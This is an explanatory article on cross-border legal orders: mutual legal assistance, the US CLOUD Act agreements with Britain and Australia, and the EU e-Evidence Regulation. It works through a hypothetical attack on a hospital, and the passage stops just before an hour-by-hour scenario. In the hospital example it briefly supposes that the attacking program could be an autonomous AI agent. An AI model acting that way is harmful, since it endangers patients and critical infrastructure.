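# Cross-border legal orders: obtaining data and shutting down online infrastructure

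## Orders that obtain data and orders that stop a service

Authorities in one country use cross-border legal orders to try to make a company in another country do something with the computers, accounts or names it controls. One kind, the disclosure order, makes the company hand over data or keep data so that it can hand them over later. The other, the disabling order, stops a web page, domain name, network address or whole machine from working.

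Police and prosecutors routinely seek data from abroad, and governments have built fast channels for these requests. The United States has agreements with the United Kingdom and Australia under the 2018 CLOUD Act, and the European Union has production orders that a company must normally answer within ten days. There are fewer channels for orders to disable a service, and they are narrower.

### A hospital, a server and a domain name

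Suppose a harmful program is attacking a hospital in country A. It runs on servers rented from a company in country B, and the hospital's infected machines receive their instructions through a domain name registered in country C. The program could be ordinary malware or an AI agent that chooses its own next step. Most of the relevant law does not distinguish between the two.

Four kinds of company keep a program like this online, and all of them count here as service providers. A hosting firm runs the physical machines and rents out capacity on them. A network operator carries traffic to and from the machines' numerical IP addresses. A registrar sells domain names to the public and keeps the customers' details. A registry maintains the master list of names under one ending, such as .com or .de, which other computers use to find the address behind a name. One company may fill several of these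 roles. If the renter bought through a reseller, the hosting firm may not know who the real customer is.

| Provider | What it could disclose | What it could disable | What would still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting firm (B) | Renter's name and payments, connection logs, a copy of the disc | Files, the customer's account, the server | Copies of the program on other firms' machines |
| Network operator (B) | Traffic records, the subscriber behind an address | Traffic to and from the address | The server, which can go on computing and may have a second connection |
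| Registrar (C) | Registrant's name, e-mail address and payments | The domain name | The server, for any machine that knows its IP address or a spare name |
| Registry (C) | The name's registrar, sometimes the registrant | The name's entry in the master list | The same as for the registrar |

The mildest demand is preservation, which requires the firm to copy the data or suspend routine deletion, and the customer may not notice. The most drastic is surrender, which requires the firm to give up the machine or control of the domain name. Surrender can both obtain data and stop a service. Police who remove a server from a data centre get its data and stop the program running on it, whereas copying the disc would get them the same data without stopping the program.

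None of this needs a court if the company is willing. Hosting firms commonly forbid attacks in their terms of service, and a cooperative firm may cut off a customer within hours of an e-mail from country A's police. Compulsion matters when the firm ignores the e-mail, doubts who sent it, or depends on such customers for its revenue.

What a legal instrument is worth to the hospital then depends on the answers to six questions:

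- What does it compel the provider to do?
- Who may issue it?
- How quickly must the provider obey?
- Who may refuse, and on what grounds?
- What is the penalty for disobedience?
- Is the program still running once everyone has complied?

A legal instrument can do very well on the first five and still not help the hospital because it does poorly on the sixth. If the hosting firm gives investigators the renter's name within eight hours, they have a suspect, but the attack on the hospital continues.

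### Why a court order stops at the border

A state can make rules that apply abroad, but its authority to carry them out by force, known as jurisdiction to enforce, normally ends at its own border.

The classic authority is the Permanent Court of International Justice's *The Case of the S.S. Lotus* (1927). In August 1926 a French steamer, the Lotus, collided on the high seas with a Turkish one, the Boz-Kourt, and eight Turkish sailors and passengers died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. France objected that only French courts could try him, and lost. In the judgment's best-known passage, the court held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another state" unless custom or a treaty permits it. The court added that a state may judge, on its own soil, conduct that took place elsewhere, so Turkey could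 try the officer because he was in Turkey.

The same reasoning applies to the attack on the hospital. Country A can make the attack a crime under its own law and try the attacker if it gets hold of them. Its judge can also sign an order addressed to the hosting firm in B. But fines, searches and arrests have to happen where the firm has money, premises or staff, and if all of those are in B, country A's officers cannot act against them. If the firm has a subsidiary or a bank account in A, country A can apply pressure within its own territory, which is why a local presence matters so much in cross-border data law.

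A teaching module from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) treats unauthorised access to computers abroad as a violation of sovereignty, even when the purpose is to trace or stop a cyberattack. On this view, country A's police would violate B's sovereignty if they bypassed the firm and broke into the server over the internet, even if they never entered B.

States differ in how closely they follow the rule. Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, writes that the United Kingdom has long supported the restrictive view, while the United States has often acted beyond its borders since the Second World War, including to enforce its laws. Lubin, in *The prohibition on extraterritorial enforcement jurisdiction in the datasphere*, argues that territorial lines fit the internet badly and that the law needs finer distinctions between kinds of police conduct online.

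Many states have already loosened the rule somewhat for data. The *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026) comes from a joint project of Europol, the EU's police agency, and Eurojust, its agency for cooperation between prosecutors. In it, authorities in 18 of the 27 EU member states said that their national law lets them order a provider abroad to produce data, on the model of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty. Authorities in the other nine said that they had no such power. Thirteen states also have a legal basis, following a later protocol to the convention, for asking a foreign registrar to identify who registered a domain name. Country A might use such a power to get the registrant's name from the registrar in C, but the domain would keep working.

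*Anchoring the need to revise cross-border access to e-evidence* (Vazquez Maymir, 2020) cites a 2016 European Commission questionnaire in which direct requests had uncertain results for two reasons. Their legal basis was unclear, and domestic production orders were difficult to enforce abroad.

### How a mutual legal assistance request travels

A country that wants compulsory measures taken in another country normally asks that country to take them. Courts used to do this with letters rogatory, formal requests from one court to another that usually went through embassies. Treaties later set regular procedures for these requests, starting in Europe with a 1959 Council of Europe convention. The European Union and the United States signed their own agreement in 2003. Under this system, called mutual legal assistance, one government asks another to take a step in a criminal case, and the second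 government acts under its own law.

In the hospital case the request would go roughly like this:

1. An investigator in A traces the attack to an IP address and identifies the hosting firm in B that uses it. The investigator may ask B's police to have the data preserved while the paperwork is under way.
2. A prosecutor or judge in A drafts the request. It sets out the facts, the suspected offence, the data wanted and their relevance, often in translation.
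3. A's central authority, typically an office in the justice ministry, checks the draft and sends it to its counterpart in B.
4. B's central authority compares the request with the treaty and with B's own law. It can refuse, or send the request back for more facts.
5. A prosecutor in B takes the request to a court there, if B's law requires a court order, and the court applies B's standard of proof.
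6. B's authorities serve the order on the hosting firm. For the firm this is now a domestic order with domestic penalties.
7. The firm gives the data to B's authorities, who pass them back to A through the central authorities.

If the data show that the program takes its instructions from a server in country D, the investigator starts again at step one.

Most of the waiting can happen in the middle of the list, as it does in the United States. The Justice Department's Office of International Affairs handles a large share of the world's requests because so many big providers are American. Foreign investigators who want the content of messages must meet the US standard of probable cause, which many from other legal traditions find hard to satisfy. Vazquez Maymir recounts that the office began to build up a backlog in 2009. Congress passed a law that year to let the office handle requests centrally,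 through a court in the District of Columbia, but did not provide the funding to match. By 2015 a hiring freeze had left the office short of staff, its case-management system had not been significantly upgraded since 1999, and it was turning away foreign requests it considered too minor.

Supporters of replacing mutual legal assistance usually argue that it is inherently too slow for electronic data. Vazquez Maymir thinks the Commission never proved this, and puts more weight on under-resourced offices and on a political preference, led by the United States, for letting police deal directly with companies. Both explanations can be partly right. More staff would shorten the queue at step four, but two central authorities and a foreign court would still have to handle every request.

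The EU has removed some of these steps among its own members. Under mutual recognition, one member state carries out another's judicial order with few grounds for refusal. For evidence, the European Investigation Order applies this principle and replaces mutual legal assistance between all member states except Denmark and Ireland. The foreign prosecutor must still go through an authority in the executing state to reach the provider.

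### How long it takes, and how often investigators need it

The European Commission's *E-evidence* page gives an average of ten months for mutual legal assistance and up to 120 days for a European Investigation Order. The Commission has long cited the ten-month figure, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Seven Days Out*, a trade-press article from August 2026, so it is not a new measurement and is best read as an order of magnitude.

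The newer SIRIUS figures show how often judicial authorities complained about delays, rather than how many months requests took. They come from 63 survey responses from authorities across the EU about their work in 2024. Of the respondents, 73% named the length of the procedure among their three main problems with requests to countries outside the EU, and 38% named the lack of timely answers in urgent cases. Delays were a less common complaint between member states, but 38% still cited the length of mutual legal assistance, and 25% said that authorities did not always respect the deadlines for investigation orders.

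Data can disappear in the meantime. In the same survey, 41% of respondents had found that data held abroad were already gone by the time they submitted a request. Another 43% had made no such request that year, so the share among those who had was about seven in ten. These figures exclude any data lost during the months of waiting after a request.

The share of criminal investigations that need data from abroad is much less certain than the official figure suggests. Eurojust's *Growing number of data requests and complex legal landscape among key challenges* (2026), a press release from August, puts it at over half "today". The Commission's 2018 impact assessment for its e-evidence proposal made the same claim, which Vazquez Maymir traced to an online survey that ran for 17 days in October 2017. The survey drew 76 responses, mostly from police officers, and the largest groups were specialists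 in cybercrime and financial crime. The median guesses were that electronic evidence matters in 85% of investigations and that 65% of those need a request to a provider in another jurisdiction. Multiplying the two gives 55%, which is now a nine-year-old guess by people whose work depends unusually heavily on data.

The growth in demand is better documented, because companies count the requests they receive. Europol and Eurojust added up the figures published by eight companies, including Google, Meta, TikTok and Snap. EU authorities sent these companies 303,289 data requests in 2024, 14% more than the year before and about 3.5 times the 2018 total. The companies produced data in 76% of cases, the highest rate since the series began. Rates ranged from 83% at Google to 10% at Reddit.

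The Council of the EU's *Better access to e-evidence to fight crime* describes two routes to data held by American providers. Authorities can ask the provider directly for voluntary cooperation, or they can go through the US government using mutual legal assistance. Among the EU police officers in the SIRIUS survey, 57% said they used direct requests most, against 14% for mutual legal assistance. Judges and prosecutors still rely on the formal channels, partly because direct requests generally yield only non-content data, such as subscriber details and connection logs, and partly because in some countries evidence from a foreign provider is admissible only if it came through judicial cooperation.

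These numbers are weak evidence about the companies in the hospital example, because the eight companies in the sample are mostly consumer platforms, and Google and Meta alone account for 82% of the requests. A small hosting firm in B may have no portal for foreign police and no staff to answer them. One officer told the SIRIUS researchers about a case closer to the hospital's, in which direct requests to countries outside the EU had produced subscriber data and images of servers. The officer said mutual legal assistance would have been too slow to help. A server image is a copy of the machine's contents, and a provider can make one without switching the machine off.

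## The US agreements with the United Kingdom and Australia on access to data

Direct requests to American companies have mostly produced subscriber details and connection logs, partly because US statutes such as the Stored Communications Act forbid providers to give the content of communications to foreign governments, with few exceptions. Salgado (2025), who had been Google's director of law enforcement and information security for 13 years, told a House subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Richard Salgado* that violating this ban can be a felony.

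Lawyers call a law of this kind a blocking statute. Matt Perault and Salgado illustrate a benefit and a drawback of the statute in *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements*, a policy brief from the Washington think tank CSIS. If Iran ordered Microsoft to wiretap a dissident's e-mail account, the statute would give Microsoft a sound legal reason to refuse. But an American e-mail company also had to refuse a British order even when the user, crime and victim were all in Britain. Some governments responded by considering laws that would require companies to store data within the country, or by harassing and arresting the companies' local employees.

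US prosecutors had served a warrant on Microsoft for e-mails stored in Ireland, and in 2016 a federal appeals court held that such warrants could not compel a company to produce data stored only abroad. The Supreme Court heard argument in the Microsoft Ireland case. According to the CSIS brief, the Justice Department wanted to avoid a defeat and saw a chance to end the case through legislation. Congress included the CLOUD Act in a must-pass spending bill, which President Trump signed on 23 March 2018. Under one part of the Act, US warrants cover data controlled by a provider under US jurisdiction, wherever the servers are. Another part lets the US government lift the blocking statutes for particular countries through executive agreements.

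### What the agreements allow

Section 2523 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code sets the conditions for these agreements. The Attorney General, with the Secretary of State's concurrence, must certify that the other country's law offers "robust" protection for privacy and civil liberties. The factors in that decision include fair trials, freedom of expression, oversight of the agencies that will collect the data, and either membership of the Budapest Convention or equivalent laws on cybercrime. Courts cannot review the certification, but Congress has 180 days to block an agreement by joint resolution.

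The United Kingdom signed its agreement in October 2019, and it came into force in October 2022. Australia signed in December 2021, and its agreement came into force in January 2024. Perault and Salgado describe the two agreements as very similar and nearly as broad as the statute allows.

Both agreements cover only information. Section 2523 requires every order to be "for the purpose of obtaining information" about the prevention, detection, investigation or prosecution of serious crime. The British agreement defines an order as a legal instrument "requiring the disclosure or production of Covered Data" (Boyd, 2019). An instruction to delete a file, suspend an account or cut off a server is therefore not an order under that agreement, however serious the crime.

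A serious crime is one with a maximum prison sentence of at least three years. Investigators can get subscriber details alone, or have data preserved, on easier terms:

| What investigators want | For which crimes | Ban on targeting the other country's people | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored content and traffic data | Serious crime | Yes | None |
| Live interception | Serious crime, if no less intrusive method would work | Yes | A fixed, limited period |
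| Subscriber details alone | Any crime | No | None |
| Preservation | Any crime | No | 90 days, extendable once by 90 |

The targeting restrictions favour the United States. British orders may not target American companies, anyone inside the United States, or US citizens and permanent residents anywhere. American orders may not target companies or people in the United Kingdom, but they may target a British citizen living in Spain. Neither government may target a permitted person to learn about a protected one, or issue an order to collect data for another government. Each order must identify a specific person, account, address or device.

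British investigators also gain an easier legal standard. They apply British law rather than the American test of probable cause, but each order must have a "reasonable justification based on articulable and credible facts" and be subject to oversight by a judge or other independent authority before or during enforcement.

Some restrictions apply only after the data have arrived. American prosecutors need British permission to use the data as evidence when they seek the death penalty, and British prosecutors need American permission when the case raises US concerns about free speech.

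### Where the compulsion comes from

The agreements remove a legal obstacle to disclosure without creating a duty to disclose. Under the agreement with the United Kingdom, an order's legal effect "derives solely from the law of the Issuing Party". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Resources for Providers Receiving Legal Process Subject to a CLOUD Act Agreement* tells American companies that US law permits them to comply. British or Australian law determines whether they must.

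Britain claims power under its own statutes to compel foreign companies. In *The U.K.-U.S. Data Access Agreement*, Deedman and Propp (2025) recount that Parliament made interception orders explicitly extraterritorial in 2014. The Crime (Overseas Production Orders) Act 2019 then let police and prosecutors obtain stored data from providers abroad for use at trial. But the limits on jurisdiction to enforce still apply. Britain can put pressure on Google through the company's staff and assets in London, but it has no such leverage over a small hosting firm in Ohio with no British business. The agreement also provides no way to have an American court enforce the order. In *First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement*, Salgado (2025) expects that some providers may decline requests, and therefore regards mutual legal assistance as a necessary fallback.

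The lack of compulsion also causes problems when an American request reaches a British provider. The provider must find its own justification under data protection law for handing over a customer's data, and it faces penalties if it gets this wrong. Some British providers have told Deedman and Propp privately that they would prefer a clear duty under British law. Deedman and Propp think neither government is likely to impose one, because it would contradict the basic design of the agreements.

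Each government sends its orders through one office: the Home Office's Investigatory Powers Unit, a section of the Australian Attorney-General's Department, or the US Justice Department's Office of International Affairs. That office checks each order and attaches a certificate that it complies with the agreement. A provider that has reason to believe an order does not comply, for example because the account belongs to an American, complains first to the office that sent it. If that fails, the provider can go to its own government's office, which can declare that the agreement does not apply, and the bar on disclosure then returns. If the two governments fail to settle a dispute, either can also exclude a whole category of orders, but neither can take the other to court. The agreement itself sets no deadline for the provider's answer and no penalty for refusing.

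### What the agreements have been used for

British authorities sent 20,142 requests to American providers in the two years to October 2024, according to the Justice Department's first report to Congress. They issued 20,105 under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, mostly as wiretap orders, and the other 37 as overseas production orders for stored data. American authorities sent 63 requests to British providers in the same period, all but one for stored data. Salgado had expected an imbalance, because most British providers have few customers abroad and American orders are not allowed to target people in Britain.

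Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (2026) compares the British total with the 4,507 wiretap orders that US federal and state authorities obtained in criminal cases in 2022 and 2023. The comparison is rough because British interception warrants also cover stored messages. Deedman and Propp point out that some providers can supply only stored messages, and that some British agencies lack the power to use production orders and must use interception warrants instead. Still, the Justice Department told Congress, in a passage quoted by the Australian technology magazine Information Age, that most of the British requests were for real-time interception "for lead purposes".

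The British agreement therefore has uses beyond prosecution. Police and intelligence agencies use material from interception warrants to find people and to learn what they are planning. British prosecutors cannot use this material as evidence except in unusual circumstances.

Britain credited the agreement with 368 arrests, the seizure of 3.5 tons of drugs and 94 firearms, and the identification of 41 threats to life and 100 threats of harm. In a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), the government described some earlier cases. In one, police used information from a provider to locate and arrest a murder suspect who was trying to leave the country. In another, data from an American provider identified a boat carrying more than 1.5 tonnes of class A drugs, which officers then seized.

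It is hard to judge how good these results are. Salgado dates the 368 arrests to the first half of 2024, whereas *The U.K.’s Decryption Order, the CLOUD Act, and Recommended Next Steps* (Daskal, 2025) gives the same figure for the first two years. If requests came at an even pace, there were about 14 per arrest on Salgado's dating and about 55 on Daskal's. Neither ratio is a success rate, because one investigation may need many warrants and a warrant may prevent a crime without leading to an arrest. Salgado complains that the Justice Department did not reveal what share of the requests produced anything useful, which crimes they concerned or how many Americans' communications they collected.

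Salgado also thinks the agreement has failed to reduce the load on the American mutual legal assistance system, which was one of Congress's aims. Wiretaps could never have gone through that system, and Britain still uses it at the same rate as before. Britain's 37 production orders replaced at most 37 requests to the Justice Department, while American use of the agreement spared the British authorities 62 requests. That may change, since Britain expects to issue many more production orders as investigators get used to them, perhaps more than interception orders.

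Salgado also criticizes the agreement for weakening US government oversight. Under mutual legal assistance, the government learns something about each investigation for which a foreign state wants an American company's help. With the agreement, the order goes straight to the company, and the government may hear of it only if the company objects. In his testimony, Salgado suggested sending the government a copy of each demand, with a short period for objections in some cases.

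Australia has used its agreement much less. Its agencies began using it only in the second half of 2024 and had issued 107 orders by 3 September 2025, according to the Department of Home Affairs, which corrected an earlier figure of 127. Some American providers returned data in as little as three days, whereas the older government-to-government route regularly took more than twelve months, the department told Information Age. Discord and Snapchat handed over 19 months of one user's conversations, according to a Victorian court judgment.

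In Australia, orders for message content have worked better for stored messages than for live ones. Australian law defines live interception narrowly, as a livestream or recording, and does not require providers to supply either if they lack the technical capability. The department supports a bill that would let providers copy messages from their servers and send the copies instead. The preference for live interception in the overall figures therefore reflects British requests, which make up nearly all the known traffic.

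### Apple, renewals and the next agreements

In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to retain the ability to read customers' iCloud data. The order was a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the means to help with investigations. Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection keeps the encryption keys on users' devices, so Apple cannot read the data even in response to a lawful request. Apple withdrew the feature for British users and challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases. The original demand covered iCloud customers anywhere in the world, according to a court filing described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

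Three months before the story broke, the Justice Department had renewed its certification that British law robustly protected privacy. Two members of Congress, Alex Padilla and Zoe Lofgren, asked the Attorney General to re-examine that finding (Stars and Stripes, 2025). They argued that the British demand violated the agreement.

Section 2523 forbids the terms of an agreement from creating any obligation that a provider be able to decrypt data. The Justice Department holds that Britain's notice takes effect under British law alone, so the agreement creates no such obligation. That fits the wording of the statute. Daskal thinks an order coupled with a decryption demand violates at least the spirit of the Act, and notes that the agreement makes the British demand more useful. Without the agreement, US law would forbid Apple to give Britain the content.

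This gives the United States some leverage. Salgado and Propp (2025), in *Patching the U.K.’s Zero-Day Security Exploit*, propose using the clause on excluded categories to stop Britain from invoking the agreement for data from any American provider on which it had imposed such a demand. Daskal adds that the United States could threaten to terminate the whole agreement, which takes one month's notice.

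The dispute continued after the two governments reached an understanding in August 2025. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Britain later narrowed its demand to users in the United Kingdom and that Apple went back to the tribunal. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, which ministers had refused to confirm for almost two years. It has yet to decide whether the notice is lawful. The hearing should take place in the first half of 2027, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026). In late November, new British users still could not turn the feature on, though users elsewhere could, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

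Britain thus got a foreign company to withdraw part of a service. It relied on its own statute and on the company's many British customers, and it wanted to keep its access to data.

The agreement with Britain will expire in October 2027, five years after it entered into force, unless the two governments extend it in writing. This renewal is separate from the five-year review that the CLOUD Act requires, which the Justice Department's certification in November 2024 satisfied. The review of the Australian agreement is due in December 2026 if one counts five years from signature, as Deedman and Propp do.

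Canada has been negotiating an agreement with the United States since March 2022 and had not reached one by December 2025. Balsillie Papers opposes an agreement, arguing that a company's compliance staff would replace Canadian courts and officials as the check on foreign demands. It favours giving mutual legal assistance more resources and keeping the judicial check. The Canadian Bar Association wants Canadian judges to authorise disclosures under any agreement.

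The European Union was also still negotiating in mid-2025. Its plans do not include live interception, so an EU agreement would probably be closer to the conventional picture of police collecting stored evidence.

### What Britain could do for the hospital

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example is in Manchester and the hosting firm is the small one in Ohio. British investigators could ask the firm to preserve the server's data for 90 days and to supply the renter's name and payment details. They would not need to establish the renter's nationality first.

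To get the contents of the disc, the investigators would have to make reasonable efforts to establish that the person using or controlling the account was neither American nor in the United States. This is difficult when they are still trying to find out who the customer is. If the customer rented through an American reseller, which is a protected company, and the reseller counts as controlling the account, the agreement would not cover the data and the investigators would need mutual legal assistance. Even if the program were an AI agent acting on its own, they would still have to try to establish who used or controlled the account.

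Live interception could do more for the hospital. If the firm copied the traffic between its server and the infected machines, investigators could learn which other hospitals the program had reached, warn them, and tell their network staff which addresses to block. Even if encryption hid the instructions, the pattern of connections would show which machines were receiving them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States and Australia Enter CLOUD Act Agreement* lists ransomware and the sabotage of critical infrastructure among the crimes that the agreement should help to prevent.

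However, interception works only while the server is running, so investigators who depend on it have a reason to leave the server on. If they decide that stopping the attack matters more, they cannot get an order under the agreement to do so. The firm may choose to cut off its customer once it learns about the attack, but the agreement does not require it to. Britain may be unable to punish the firm even for refusing to hand over data.

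If the domain name's registrar is in Australia, neither agreement helps, because each is only between the United States and one other country. The British agreement might cover an American registrar. It applies to companies that let the public communicate or that store or process data for the public, and selling domain names may not be enough to qualify. If it is, the registrar could tell the investigators who registered the name, but the infected machines could still use the name to find the server.

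## European Production and Preservation Orders

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023) lets judges and prosecutors in one EU member state send a binding order for data directly to a provider in another. If the provider disobeys, the authorities in the provider's state must normally enforce the order, whereas under the American agreements the requesting country must find its own way to compel the provider.

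After the terrorist attacks in Brussels in March 2016, ministers called for faster access to digital evidence. The Commission proposed the law in 2018, and it has applied since 18 August 2026 in every member state except Denmark.

A European Production Order requires a provider to hand over data, while a European Preservation Order requires it to keep data that investigators may ask for later. Both cover only data the provider holds when the order arrives, so neither allows live interception, which makes up most British requests to American companies. Neither order requires a provider to decrypt anything.

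According to the preamble, an order must also concern a specific offence "that has already taken place". Investigators therefore could not use one to examine a program on a foreign server that looked dangerous but had not yet been involved in any crime.

### Which companies must answer

The Regulation covers all four kinds of company in the hospital example, as well as services that hide a domain owner's identity. According to the preamble, it includes companies that deal in domain names and IP addresses because their records may identify who is behind a malicious website. These companies could also disable the website's domain name, but the Regulation covers them only as sources of information.

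The provider must offer services in the EU and have a substantial connection to it, such as an office or many users there, or advertising aimed at a member state. The location of the data does not matter. The law does not cover a small hosting firm in Ohio merely because Europeans can open its website, but it probably does if the site is in German with prices in euros.

The companion law, Directive (EU) 2023/1544, requires each provider to name an addressee for orders in the EU, either one of its own establishments or a legal representative. The addressee must have the power and resources to comply, and is jointly liable with the provider. The member state where the addressee is located becomes the executing state, which the Regulation calls the enforcing state. Ireland will handle many cases because many large technology companies have their European base there, as The Irish Times noted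 in *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre* (2026).

A company that is established in one member state and sells only there is exempt from the Directive's requirement to name an addressee, according to Conventus Law's *EU e-Evidence day one is approaching*. A prosecutor in another member state therefore has nobody to send an order to.

### From the judge to the provider

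The more revealing the data, the stricter the conditions:

| What investigators want | Who must issue or approve the order | For which crimes | Notice to the executing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber details, or IP addresses needed only to identify a user | Judge, court or prosecutor | Any | No |
| Other traffic data, and content | Judge or court | Maximum sentence of at least three years, or a listed offence | Usually |
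| Preservation of any data | Judge, court or prosecutor | Any | No |

The listed offences include terrorism and, when the offender uses a computer system, child sexual abuse, payment fraud and attacks on other computer systems. The maximum sentence does not matter for these offences, so investigators in the hospital case could seek content even if their national law set a low maximum sentence for the attack.

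Police may draft an order if national law gives them the power to gather evidence, but an authority listed in the table's second column must approve it. Orders for content always need approval before they are sent. In an emergency, police can send a preservation order or a request for subscriber details first and seek approval within 48 hours, if they could do the same in a domestic case.

An order for data on a rented server would normally go to whoever controls the data, but that may be the customer, who is the suspect here. The Regulation lets investigators go directly to the hosting firm if they cannot identify the customer despite reasonable efforts, or if contacting the customer might harm the investigation. They can also tell the firm to keep the request secret. Unlike British investigators seeking the contents of an American server, they do not have to try to establish the customer's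 nationality first.

If a provider runs infrastructure for a public authority, only the state where that authority is located can issue an order for the data. If the attackers had hijacked a Czech town council's cloud server, German investigators could not have used either kind of order for the data on it.

The provider receives a standard certificate rather than the order itself. The certificate identifies the issuing authority, the account or other identifier, the kind of data and the criminal law involved. It leaves out the summary of the case and the reasons the order is necessary and proportionate. *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026) points out that a provider may therefore be unable to spot a defect in the order.

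### Who can refuse

When investigators ask for content or most traffic data, they must normally send the certificate to the executing state's authority as well. That authority also receives the case summary and the reasons, and has ten days to object. It can refuse on four grounds:

- Its own law protects the data, for example through lawyer-client privilege or press freedom.
- In exceptional situations, disclosure would manifestly breach a fundamental right.
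- The prosecution would try someone twice for the same offence.
- The conduct is not a crime in the executing state. This ground is unavailable for certain categories of offence that carry at least three years in the issuing state.

Investigators can skip the notice if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the crime took place in their own state and that the person whose data they want lives there. For a crime in France, a French court could obtain a French resident's e-mails from a company in Ireland without notifying any Irish authority. The hospital's investigators could probably meet the first condition, because under the preamble ransomware can count as a crime committed where the victim is, but they could not meet the second without knowing who had rented the server.

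A provider has less room to object. It can report that the certificate is incomplete, that the data no longer exist, or that disclosure might interfere with a legal privilege or press freedom. If it needs more information to carry out the order, its deadline pauses until the issuing authority replies, which can take up to five days. A careless certificate could therefore leave investigators waiting far longer than the eight hours they were hoping for.

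A provider can also object that a law outside the EU forbids disclosure. Suppose the Ohio firm has European customers and a representative in Dublin, and a German judge orders it to produce the contents of a server. US law still forbids the firm to give content to a foreign government, because the EU and the United States have not concluded an agreement. The firm has ten days to file an objection. If the German authority wants to maintain the order, it must ask a German court to review it, and the firm keeps the data in the meantime.

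The court first decides whether the American law applies and forbids the disclosure. If it does, the court weighs the interests behind that law against Germany's need for the evidence. It also considers where the crime and its victims were, how closely the provider is connected to the United States, and what penalties the provider might face. The court can uphold the order even if American law forbids the disclosure, and the provider would then have to break one country's law or the other. The Regulation sets no deadline for the court's decision.

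If a provider ignores an order, the issuing authority can ask the executing state to enforce it. That state has five working days to decide whether to recognise the order, and then gives the addressee a formal demand with a new deadline. The addressee can object again on limited grounds. If the addressee still has no valid excuse, the executing state must fine it.

Member states must allow fines of up to 2% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover. That could be billions of euros for a large technology company, but it is at most €100,000 for a hosting firm with a turnover of €5 million. A fine of that size may not deter a firm that makes its money from criminal customers.

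### What an emergency speeds up

A provider normally has ten days to hand over data. If the executing state's authority is reviewing the order, the provider waits until the authority clears the order or the ten days end.

In an emergency, the provider must hand over the data within eight hours, without waiting for the notified authority to respond. That authority has 96 hours from receiving the notice to object to the use of the data, which investigators usually have by then. If it objects, the investigators must delete the data or restrict how they use it.

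An emergency is an imminent threat to someone's life, physical integrity or safety. It can also be an imminent threat to critical infrastructure, but only if damage to the infrastructure would put people in such danger. This includes danger from serious harm to basic supplies or to the core functions of the state. An attack that shut down an intensive care unit would qualify under the first part of the definition alone, and an attack on a power station might qualify under the second.

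The preamble acknowledges that cyberattacks can move too fast for existing procedures, but the Regulation's shorter deadlines are all for obtaining data. When a hospital or power station is threatened, investigators are entitled to the attacker's records within eight hours, but the server can lawfully keep running during that time. Other EU legislation does set a one-hour deadline for removing terrorist content.

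A preservation order also leaves the server running. It is meant to keep data from being removed, deleted or altered until investigators can request them through a production order, a European Investigation Order or mutual legal assistance. The provider must keep the data for 60 days, which the issuing authority can extend by 30. If the authority confirms within that time that it has issued a request for the data, the provider must keep them for as long as necessary for the request.

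A preservation order does not prevent a hosting firm from cutting off the customer once it has copied the disc, but the firm would do so at its own risk. The Regulation protects a provider from liability to its users for harm that results solely from obeying an order in good faith. A preservation order does not require the firm to switch off the customer's server, so the firm would have to rely on its terms of service to do so. Deleting the account without making a copy would breach the order. A cautious firm might therefore change nothing until the police told it what they wanted.

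### An incomplete start

The EU's new system began without much of the national law it needs. Member states had until 18 February 2026 to write the Directive into national law, but only four of the states bound by it had adopted legislation by then, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The EU's e-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August* (2026). In March the Commission sent letters of formal notice to 22 member states, as it announced in *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives*. These letters are the first stage of an infringement case, and the states had two months to reply.

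Conventus Law reported that eleven states had laws in place by mid-August. That count includes Denmark, which passed its own rules although the EU package does not bind it. Six more states, including the Netherlands and Spain, had published drafts. Ten others, including France and Poland, had shown no public progress.

These delays limit where authorities can send orders, because national law governs how a provider names its addressee. In informal guidance from late July, Commission staff took the view that authorities cannot send an order to a provider that has been unable to name an addressee, even in an emergency. They also advised authorities not to send orders to addressees in states that had not yet nominated an enforcing authority.

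For a time, the law's preamble and standard forms suggested that in an emergency, investigators could turn to another of a provider's European establishments if the provider had not named an addressee on time. The binding article allows this only when an existing addressee fails to respond. In June 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2026) treated the difference as an obvious error and proposed deleting the wider wording, subject to the European Parliament's approval. Salgado and colleagues still described the wider route that month.

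The system for sending the certificates was also unfinished. The Regulation provides for a secure network linking national computer systems, and every member state chose to use JUDEX, the Commission's software, rather than build its own. This gives providers a single system to connect to, but in August the member states were still introducing it at different speeds. Providers could get login details only after registering an addressee. If the network is unavailable, authorities must send certificates by another secure means, and the deadlines still apply.

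Authorities have begun to use the orders, but nobody has published how many they have sent. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026), on 25 September, that EU authorities had started issuing requests. In December, Morgan, Guard and Rexin referred only to "indicators" of this in *e-Evidence Orders are coming, what can your organisation do to prepare*. They listed Germany, Finland, Italy, Slovakia and Sweden among the states whose authorities could issue orders. Neither article described a particular case.

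Specialist prosecutors spent two days in late November discussing how to adapt to the new rules, according to Eurojust's *European Judicial Cybercrime Network holds 21st plenary meeting on digital evidence* (2026). Eurojust has also set up a support office that helps national authorities draft certificates and settle disagreements.

Nobody will be able to judge for some time whether providers meet the deadlines. Member states must record how many orders they issue, how many succeed and how long the data take to arrive. The Regulation requires the Commission to publish these figures by 30 June each year, but only from August 2027, so the first compulsory report is due in June 2028.

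### The hospital, hour by hour

Suppose now that the hospital is in Munich, the hosting firm in Prague and the domain registrar in Helsinki. All three countries have passed the necessary laws, and both companies have named addressees. If everyone cooperates, the case could go like this:

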